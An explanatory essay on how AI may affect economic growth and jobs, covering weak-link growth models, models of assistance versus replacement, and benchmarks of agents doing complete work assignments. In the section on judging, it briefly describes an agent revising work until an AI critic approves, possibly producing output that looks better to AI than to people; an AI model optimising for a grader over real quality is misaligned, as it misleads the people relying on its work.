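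*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed "the vast majority of the weak links". The historical record so far is consistent with this. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none changed the long-run rate.

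Much of that steady growth depended on automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Machines improve much faster than people do, so most of the benefit comes from moving more tasks onto them.

The two economists simulated an economy in which automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. When they based the pace on the whole private economy since 1950, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 were just 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. When they assumed instead that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passed 6% in 2030 and came close to 10% in 2040. Income then became infinite shortly before 2060, unless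 some essential tasks always needed people. An infinite income means only that the model has stopped being realistic by that date. Slides that Jones presented in May give a somewhat faster version, with 13% growth in 2040.

Jones and Tonetti ran the slower simulation three ways: with every task eventually automated, with a remnant of human work that shrinks towards zero, and with 3% of tasks that machines never learn. The three economies end up very different, but their growth is indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so watching GDP during that time would not show which case applies.

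The simulations' inputs are also less certain than the formula. No statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". With σ = 0.3, it implies that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across the private economy. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

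In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Economists see weak links as serious constraints on growth, while AI researchers and company leaders expect AI to have large effects within decades or even years.

### Automating all remote work

Virtual workers could take over, at most, all remote work. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid about 46% of all wages. They classified nearly a thousand occupations in a US Department of Labor database, using survey answers about working conditions. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day or the average worker used email less than once a month.

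Epoch AI's similar figure of 34% is a share of tasks. Matthew Barnett, who produced it, had GPT-4o label every task in the same database as remote or not. By these labels, the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Barnett suspects that Dingel and Neiman's figure is higher because their study used looser standards, since people accepted services during the pandemic, such as medical appointments by video, that they would once have expected in person. If the labels are right, a virtual worker could do part of most jobs but take over few of them completely.

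Barnett then estimated how much GDP would grow if AI did all the remote tasks. He assumed that the amount of remote work grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which might require tens of billions of AI workers, and that half of the displaced people moved to other tasks. GDP roughly doubled with σ = 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with σ = 10. The doubling is consistent with the worked example above, where automating a third of the work multiplies output by 1.5 to 2.25. Over ten years, a doubling means growth of just over 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means more than 25%.

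Barnett thinks the higher figure is more likely because of what happened in the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, about a third of American workers switched to working from home almost overnight. US GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall might have come from people who stopped working altogether. He infers that remote work substitutes easily for in-person work. But an accountant who switches to working from home is doing the same task as before, one that never needed an office. Her switch doesn't show that more accounting could make up for a shortage of nurses or builders, which is what σ measures here.

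Barnett acknowledges this other reading of the data but argues that his conclusion would still hold because the share of remote work would be larger. A larger share supports his conclusion less than he suggests, because with σ = 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving, the share would have to reach about 76% for output to rise tenfold.

His other evidence compares workers with and without a college education. A review of 682 estimates suggests that σ between the two groups is about 4 after correction for publication bias. But many graduates, such as surgeons, work in person. A graduate can also often do a non-graduate's job, while software without a body cannot do a builder's. Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5, which he took from studies of food and other goods, therefore seems to measure the relevant limit at least as well as his optimistic one. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out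 that the estimate also assumes that AI can automate largely the same tasks that people can do remotely.

### Physical work and the most valuable fields

If the remaining physical tasks limit the gain from virtual workers, robots matter as much as agents. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of those tasks growth requires. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to the timing of general-purpose robots. Once machines can do every important task, σ no longer matters much for human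 labour, and energy or other physical inputs become the weak links.

The argument is then about engineering rather than economics. The evidence for the earlier date is thin, because it rests largely on agents' rapid progress at computer tasks and on the assumption that physical tasks will follow. Robot software may improve quickly, but someone still has to manufacture, power and repair the robots.

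SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, takes the opposite approach and concentrates on a few lucrative fields. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the most capable models earn a high return. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.) They think it is a mistake to build a general test of AI around each industry's share of GDP. Their test covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law, software engineering and AI that improves itself, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance.

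The best model scores 12% on GDPx, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. The test's makers looked for tasks that are very hard for current models, so a 12% score does not mean agents can do only 12% of the work in the fields it covers. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

Revenue is a poor guide to growth, though SemiAnalysis may well be right about where AI companies will earn their money. If the work in a field accounts for 2% of the economy, making it free adds about 2% to output when σ = 0.5, however much customers pay for it at first. Insurance and government could matter more to growth than their absence from GDPx suggests, because a slow permit or an unprocessed claim can hold up work elsewhere. There is a stronger case for concentrating on a few fields when they produce knowledge that other industries can use, as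 materials science, chip design and above all AI research do.

### AI research as the task that speeds up the rest

AI research employs very few people, so by the share-times-saving rule, automating it would save almost nothing. It would matter because it would lead to better AI sooner, and that AI could take over more tasks across the economy, including further research. On this view, an agent's inability to close a company's books matters little if automated researchers can build one that can within months.

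Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to find out how close this is. O\*NET is the Labor Department's occupational database, and its entry for computer researchers is far too vague for the purpose. One listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's researchers therefore listed more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research process at a leading AI company. The category for running experiments, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working and making sure customers can access the finished model.

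The researchers rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 2, the AI assists while a person leads most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, which is close to the line between an assistant and an agent. The researchers describe their ratings as subjective and hope that better versions will show whether rising test scores reflect progress across the whole job or only in the parts that are easy to measure. A model might excel at adjusting a small language model and still be unable to coordinate five projects with no clear standard of success.

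The weak-link formula shows why an average of such ratings could mislead. If agents did fifty-nine of sixty essential tasks perfectly but people still had to decide which experiments should get scarce computing power, that decision would limit the pace of progress. Epoch's researchers recognise that forecasters would need to know which tasks must be automated for progress to accelerate sharply. They add that AI might do research in ways that make some human tasks unnecessary, such as writing summaries for colleagues.

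Even complete automation of the human part of AI research might not be enough, because research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. Suppose thinking and computing each make up half the cost of research, and σ between them is 0.5. Unlimited AI researchers would then only double the useful research input until the laboratory obtained more computing power. If σ were above 1, more thinking could make up for fewer experiments, and this ceiling would disappear. Erdil's doubts about rapid self-improvement rest on a similar limit. Automated researchers might overcome part of the limit by designing experiments that need fewer chips.

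Korinek and colleagues reach a similar result for research in general. Even in their extreme scenario, the extra research that AI makes possible raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Physical tasks still limit research in their model, ideas become harder to find, and the benefits take decades to build up. Sustaining that scenario's research effort indefinitely would raise the stock of ideas by about 10%.

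This objection to the case for AI research is weaker than it looks. The model takes AI's improvement as an input that the user sets at the start, so new ideas never lead to better AI. Korinek and colleagues say their figures for research are therefore probably a lower bound. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback and still find that growth accelerates slowly. But both models assume that research uses the same mixture of goods as the rest of the economy, so anything that slows construction or nursing also slows science. That may be reasonable for medicine, where trials need patients and laboratories, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and their main physical limit is the supply of chips and electricity.

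## Models of jobs and firms: helping a worker or replacing one

Growth models treat the economy as a long list of tasks and measure automation by how many of them machines do, but employers hire people to do whole jobs. If software takes over nine tenths of an accountant's tasks, she may become more valuable to her firm, but if it takes over the rest, the firm has little reason to keep paying her. Several recent models describe when assistance turns into replacement. They differ on whether this depends mainly on autonomy, reliability, the need for checks or the difficulty of splitting up a job.

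### Working alone or only giving advice

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs argue that what matters most is whether AI can take on work by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, people differ only in their knowledge, the share of problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people become *workers*, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become *solvers*, who help workers when they get stuck. In an accounting firm, for example, junior staff process ordinary payments and bring unusual ones to a senior colleague. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer, so she can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. If a request takes half as long as attempting a problem, she can support five workers who solve 60% of problems alone, or ten who solve 80%.

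AI then adds a very large number of identical agents. *Autonomous* agents can be workers or solvers, while *non-autonomous* ones can only answer workers' questions. The table gives wages calculated from the model's formulas, assuming people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is one half. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI can solve 85%. A wage of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

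| | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Basic AI, works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI, works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |

When agents can only give advice, the advice is free because computing power is plentiful and some of it lies idle. Someone who can solve nothing alone can then ask the advanced AI about every problem and keep the full output of 0.85. Once agents can also work alone, each one costs as much as it could produce by itself, and paying for advice takes half of that person's output. The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous agents, which do routine work for them, to an AI adviser that competes with them. People who know as much as an autonomous agent always lose, since the agent is a perfect substitute for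 them. In the advanced case, their wage falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

Autonomous AI also changes which people do routine work and which solve problems. Basic agents take over routine work and push the better human workers into problem solving. The people who still do routine work get worse help, because the best problem solvers now supervise agents. Advanced agents instead push the weaker problem solvers back into routine work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises.

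In this model, an agent that can work unaided can lower people's wages even if it isn't better than most of them. Nobody becomes unemployed, but only because the model assumes there are always more problems worth attempting than people and agents can get to. When Ide and Talamàs instead assume more computing power than there is work for it to do, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. The most knowledgeable people also stop gaining if AI can solve every problem. Another weakness is that the model puts knowledge on a single scale, so an agent that can solve a hard problem can solve all the easier ones. Patel's complaint that an AI able to solve Millennium Prize problems could not edit his videos suggests that real agents can solve some very hard problems and still fail at easier work.

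### When every step has to go right

A job can also depend on its weakest step, as in Kremer's O-ring model. David Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, arguing that making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the remaining human steps (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb turn this into a model in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over.

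Small error rates compound when the success rates of a job's steps multiply. A job with twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. If one step succeeds just 60% of the time, the job's success rate falls to 23%, and raising that step to 95% brings it back to 36%. Handing one of the strong steps to software that is also 95% reliable saves labour but does not directly change the job's success rate.

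The saved labour can still improve the result if the worker spends it on the remaining steps. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Suppose an accountant spends one hour on each of twenty steps, with a 5% chance of error on each. Doubling her time on a step halves the chance of error. Software then takes over eighteen steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. She can now spend ten hours on each of the other two, and gets each right 99.5% of the time. The chance that all twenty steps are right rises from 36% to 83%.

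If software could do each of those two steps only 60% of the time, replacing her would cut the success rate to 30%. Her work on the two steps therefore adds 53 percentage points, which is more than the success rate when she did the whole job herself. This is how partial automation can raise labour income. But if the next model can also do each of those steps 99% of the time, full automation succeeds 82% of the time and her contribution falls to less than one percentage point. Gans cautions that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the employer has a better alternative just as the worker's remaining tasks have become more valuable.

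The firm might also decide not to pay for all twenty hours. If the accountant still spends only one hour on each of her two steps, the job succeeds 75% of the time and she can serve ten clients instead of one. The firm keeps all its accountants if lower prices bring in enough new clients, but it needs far fewer if it has only its existing clients and each wants one set of accounts. So the focus mechanism protects jobs only where extra attention improves the work and customers will pay for the improvement, which is more plausible for a tax dispute than for matching payments.

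Pay also depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require, according to work by David Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans describes. When software removes the routine part of a bookkeeping clerk's job, the rest is harder and fewer people qualify, so pay can rise while employment falls. Removing the most demanding part of a job can have the opposite effect, because more people then qualify. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimates that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average, but that the effect on any one person depends on all of their skills.

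A job's average exposure to AI is a poor guide to whether AI will help a worker or replace one. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which average the automation risk of separate tasks overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives another reason to expect uneven effects, because doing one task can make a worker better at others. An accountant who reads the invoices herself may judge a disputed claim better, so she may keep reading them even though software could. Automating the first few of these linked tasks adds little output, but automating the rest adds more because she no longer needs the practice.

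### Checking once instead of at every step

The O-ring arithmetic treats a failed step as a failed job, but the agent can try again if a reviewer notices the failure. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, a *chain* is a run of consecutive steps that AI carries out, and a person checks only the final output. The agent repeats the whole chain until the output passes. If one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chain takes an average of t/(q₁ × q₂ × …) of human time.

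By this formula, using the agent for the same twenty steps looks much more worthwhile. At 95% reliability per step, the chain fails almost two times in three, yet a person makes only 2.8 checks on average, compared with 21 if she checks every step separately. At 90%, the best arrangement is two chains of ten steps, with 5.7 checks on average. Above about 93%, a single chain needs fewer checks than two, so the firm drops the middle checkpoint. Demirer and colleagues call such points *reorganisation thresholds*. Between thresholds, better AI brings diminishing returns, and at each threshold the return to further improvement usually jumps. A firm could therefore see little benefit from several new models and then reorganise its work after a small improvement.

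Chains can also take in steps that people do better. One of the paper's examples has three steps, which in a month-end close might be tracing a discrepancy, deciding how to classify an unusual cost, and drafting the entry. With its units read as minutes, the figures are:

| | Done by a person | Checking AI's attempt | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the discrepancy | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% |
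| Classifying the cost | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% |
| Drafting the entry | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% |

If the accountant considers each step separately, she should do the first two herself and leave the third to AI. This split takes 35.4 minutes of her time. If AI does all three steps and she checks only the entry, it takes her 15.6 minutes, even though AI needs nearly four attempts on average to complete the chain. AI takes over the classification step because of the steps on either side of it, although it fails at classification 70% of the time.

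This depends heavily on the assumption that checking the final output reveals any earlier mistake. The missing electricity bill is a counterexample, because the bank account balanced without it. If the accountant had to check all three steps on every attempt, the chain would take 127 minutes. Demirer and colleagues point out that longer chains can still be worthwhile when they take somewhat longer to check, but this does not address errors that a reviewer cannot see.

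The model implies that a firm may eventually need only one person, possibly with less skill, to verify the output of a long chain. It doesn't clearly predict how broad the remaining jobs will be. Employers pay for all of a worker's skills even while she does something that needs none of them, as when a professor wipes the board. Splitting a job avoids this waste but adds *hand-offs*, in which one worker explains the state of the work to the next. AI lowers the cost of broad jobs by reducing the skill they require, but it also lowers the cost of splitting them by shortening hand-offs.

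Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in records of how people use Claude. They first had a language model put the tasks of 872 occupations in order. Runs of consecutive tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. With controls for the type of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. These are correlations, and they rest on usage data published in 2025. Agents that work for days may have lengthened the chains considerably since then.

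### Which jobs come apart

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, start from the observation that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In their two-task model, AI can assist with one task while a person does the whole job, or it can do that task on its own while a person does the other. Which happens depends on the cost of separating the tasks. In a *weak bundle*, this cost is low, so the human job narrows, and employment or pay falls if lower prices do not attract enough extra demand. In a *strong bundle*, the cost is high, so AI improves the work but the person still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

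In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano describes three things that make a bundle of tasks strong. First, it can be unclear in advance which tasks a customer will need. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told his co-author that switching between AI and people for different parts of a call would take too much coordination. Second, doing one task can improve another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking with the patient. Third, when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to say who caused a mistake, and clients and regulators want someone to hold responsible.

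Accounting contains both kinds of bundle. A 2013 study put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94%, yet the US government now projects that their number will grow by 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%. Garicano argues that the clerks' tasks, recording transactions and reconciling ledgers, are easy to split off, while accountants interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits. This fits the model, but projections are weak evidence about what AI agents will do. Garicano also gives the example of travel agents, whose employment has already fallen more than 60% from its peak around 2000, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. The tasks that were hard to split off protected the travel agents who stayed, but most of the jobs still disappeared.

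Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises Garicano's view that AI moves from assisting workers to replacing them at an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which it can complete the work without a person. He compares this change to the difference between cruise control and a self-driving car. The threshold is higher for messier jobs. He also thinks workers have more to fear from unbundling, the splitting of a job into separate tasks, than from automation as such. If coordination becomes cheap, AI could take so many tasks that many more people could do what remains of the job, for less pay.

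This theory would be harder to apply to a virtual worker. The two-task model always leaves one task to a person, and much of the worker's protection comes from the cost of passing work back and forth between person and machine. An AI system that could do the whole bundle would not need these hand-offs, so a strong bundle might delay replacement and then make it more sudden. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a reason to expect this. Adopting AI is expensive, so firms are more willing to invest when they can automate an entire job, and jobs with only a few tasks are the most exposed.

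Garicano replies that organisations also need people with authority. Someone has to settle disputes that no contract or procedure covers, and others accept the decision partly because that person can be sued, fired or blamed. He accepts that AI could in principle acquire this authority, but no legal institutions for it exist yet. This is a strong argument that firms will still need a person to sign the accounts, but a much weaker one that they will need the larger group of people who prepare them.

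### Redesigning jobs around agents

An obvious objection to relying on bundles is that firms can change them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models firms that recombine the activities left after automation, either into one broad role or into several specialist ones. If AI reads a hospital's scans, for example, the hospital could ask its radiologists both to advise doctors and to oversee the AI, or it could hire separate people for each. A skill that did not affect pay before can become the main one an employer pays for. AI can also change jobs without automating any task, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another left off. Gans also finds that a bundle can protect the senior job while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears, so a study of senior accountants alone, for example, would miss the loss of junior jobs.

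Such redesign can take decades, as it did when factories switched to electric motors. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once made up more than half the workforce, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish, because nearly all its other activities depended on how operators connected calls.

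Software is much easier to install than telephone exchanges, and a new firm can divide work between people and agents from its first day, so this kind of delay would mainly affect established firms.

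## Tests that give agents a complete assignment

Whether AI helps or replaces a worker depends largely on whether it can finish a piece of work alone. Researchers test this by giving agents complete assignments, such as a floor plan, a price quote or a legal analysis, and comparing the results with a professional's work or with a list of requirements. In 2026 the best agent succeeded on 16% of assignments in one such test and 74% in another. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what the assignments were and who decided whether an agent had succeeded.

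### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index consists of work that freelancers had already sold. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers with long experience on the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and kept 240 of the 550 projects they received. Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the freelancer delivered. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives the example of a 60-hour project in which the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Projects took an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

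The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out anything that required physical presence, contact with the client, a team, or a long wait before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. They also left out work that judges could not easily assess in a web browser, such as the programming behind a website. The remaining projects lean towards design, video, audio and architecture. Several of these rules would exclude a job such as closing a company's books every month for a year.

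Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce amateurish work. They report that judges agreed 94% of the time, though two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about as often. They also audited every piece of work the judges had passed, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

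In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 passed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0.8%. The projects Manus passed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly at the cheaper ones.

The agents often failed in ways that a beginner would notice. In about 400 evaluations, 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% was inconsistent. Some work had more than one of these problems. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check what they had made, especially when checking meant looking around a building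 or playing a game.

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, based on an unfinished run. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The final score corresponds to about 38 projects and is still the highest on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. Neither Scale Labs nor the Center for AI Safety appears to have published a score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other model released since.

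The agents tested in July also had more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a larger budget and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Anthropic's models worked in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool for viewing the screen, clicking and typing. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, criticised each result, and the agent that had produced it made revisions until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

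The models probably account for most of the increase, although the published scores do not isolate the effect of this equipment. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents, and it scored only 3.75%. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the new setup, yet Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 and two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5. However, Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two, because its tokens cost more.

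When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Each model succeeded on only 15 to 38 projects, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain. But the result is a reason not to apply time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI, to remote work in general.

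### Why people still do the judging

Having three people judge each project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it. The agent opened both versions of a project in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's standard until it accepted about as many of four earlier agents' projects as the human judges had. Then they tried it on projects by newer models.

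| Agents judged | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. Even if it passed every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, people had rejected about two thirds of the projects it passed.

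One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such mistakes can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice these flaws. The Center for AI Safety says AI judges make these mistakes because they lack the same computer skills as the agents they assess. The critic may also have contributed, since an agent that keeps revising until another AI approves the work could produce something that looks better to AI than to people.

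This weakens the case for the long chains of AI work that Demirer and colleagues describe. If an agent also does the final check, and most of the work it passes should have failed, the chain saves time but leaves many mistakes undetected.

Human judges can miss things too. They spent an average of 11 minutes on work that had taken a freelancer 29 hours. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what makes judges think like a paying customer instead of reacting to superficial features. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between judges to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. Future automation rates may therefore be less reliable than the first ones, which were measured when many failures were obvious.

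### Office work written for the test

OpenAI's GDPval covers much more ordinary office work. It includes 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a customer quote from an Excel price list and looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In another, a government service representative answers an email about a retirement savings plan. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and most involve research and writing.

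*ShellBench* (2026) describes how experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it matched or beat the professional 74% of the time. GPT-5.2, a closely related model, scored 71% on GDPval and at most 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

Some tasks have become easier since experts wrote them. Over half depend on web research, and about 5% are set at a date that has now passed. For example, an agent asked to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 can now look up what happened.

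Comparable scores for later models are hard to find. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with each other instead of with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 1,861 points on this version in August, over 100 more than Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means the judge prefers the stronger model's work about 64% of the time. The ratings do not measure how often an expert would prefer either model's work to a professional's.

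Researchers at MIT gave 41 models more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from the Labor Department's job descriptions, Fortune reported in April 2026. People with experience in each field rated the results from 1 to 9, where a 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. By late 2025 about 65% of the work scored at least 7, but the chance of a 9, for "superior" work, never exceeded 50%. Models did worse on legal and IT tasks than on paperwork for construction and maintenance jobs.

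The MIT researchers estimated that success rates were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year and that most models would reach the minimum standard on 80 to 95% of text tasks by 2029. For that forecast, they assumed slower progress than the fastest they had observed. Even at a 90% success rate, an employer would not know which tenth of the work was unusable. A manager might accept that risk for internal emails, but someone would still have to check every part of a set of audited accounts, and paying for that review could cancel much of the saving.

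Agents in GDPval start with the right documents or look up public information, but in *APEX-Agents* (2026) they have to find what they need among mostly unrelated files. The recruitment and data company Mercor built 33 simulated workplaces for this test, in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and experts wrote 480 tasks set in them. For example, an agent might have to calculate what a company's shareholders would gain if it became a real estate investment trust, using a folder that also contains other companies' documents. The best score was 24% at the launch in January, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% by February.

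These tasks take an expert about two hours, much less than those in GDPval, so their length does not explain the low scores. The irrelevant files may be part of the reason. Language models were also used to make the tasks harder, so a score of 30% does not mean that an agent could do 30% of a banker's work.

Agents have improved quickly on another test that includes misleading information. According to *ShellBench*, AutomationBench has 600 public business workflows across 47 simulated applications, in which agents must follow company rules and avoid false leads in the records. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scores 41% on it, up from 18% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are thus getting better at handling distracting files, though even the new model failed most of the workflows.

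### Projects that a program can mark

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed, typically over days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks span 55 fields and include laying out a circuit board and turning a company's annual report into structured data. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software. The judge is usually a program, which compares the agent's files with a correct version that the agent cannot see.

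Marking usually has two stages. The first checks a basic requirement, such as that a machine tool's planned path avoids collisions. Work that fails scores zero. Otherwise, the program measures quality, for example how closely a machined surface matches the design. Each test run therefore produces a *pass rate*, the percentage of tasks with full marks, and an average score that includes partial credit.

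The difference between these numbers has caused confusion about how fast agents are improving. In the original results, GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest pass rate, at 24.0%. Among the commercial setups with different models, Fable 5 in Claude Code came next at 22.0%. GPT-5.5 passed 38% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest, though it earned 11% partial credit there. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported higher figures from an earlier version of the paper, 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest group.

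Two months later, OpenAI's launch table gave GPT-6 Astra 59.3%, but this is probably an average score with partial credit, so it shouldn't be compared with the pass rates that Sun and colleagues reported. The same table gives Fable 5 48.7%, which is closer to the roughly 40% it averaged with partial credit across Sun and colleagues' three groups of tasks than to its 22% pass rate. OpenAI also used each model's best result at any effort setting. Google DeepMind has published both kinds of figure. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, which tracks published results, its 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October was a pass rate, while a 75.8% in November included partial credit.

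The clearest recent comparison is on a revised set of 122 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed these results in late November:

| Model | Tasks passed | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

Pass rates have clearly risen since the summer, but the change in tasks makes it hard to tell by how much. All 122 tasks are public, so developers could train models on them or on similar work. For this reason, Sun and colleagues keep most of their tasks private and plan to replace the public ones regularly.

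The pass rate is the more useful number for anyone hoping to hand work over. An average score of 73% could mean that most results need small corrections, or that some are perfect and others worthless. Either way, a person has to find which parts are wrong. Partial credit better indicates how useful the agent would be as an assistant to someone who planned to check and finish the work anyway.

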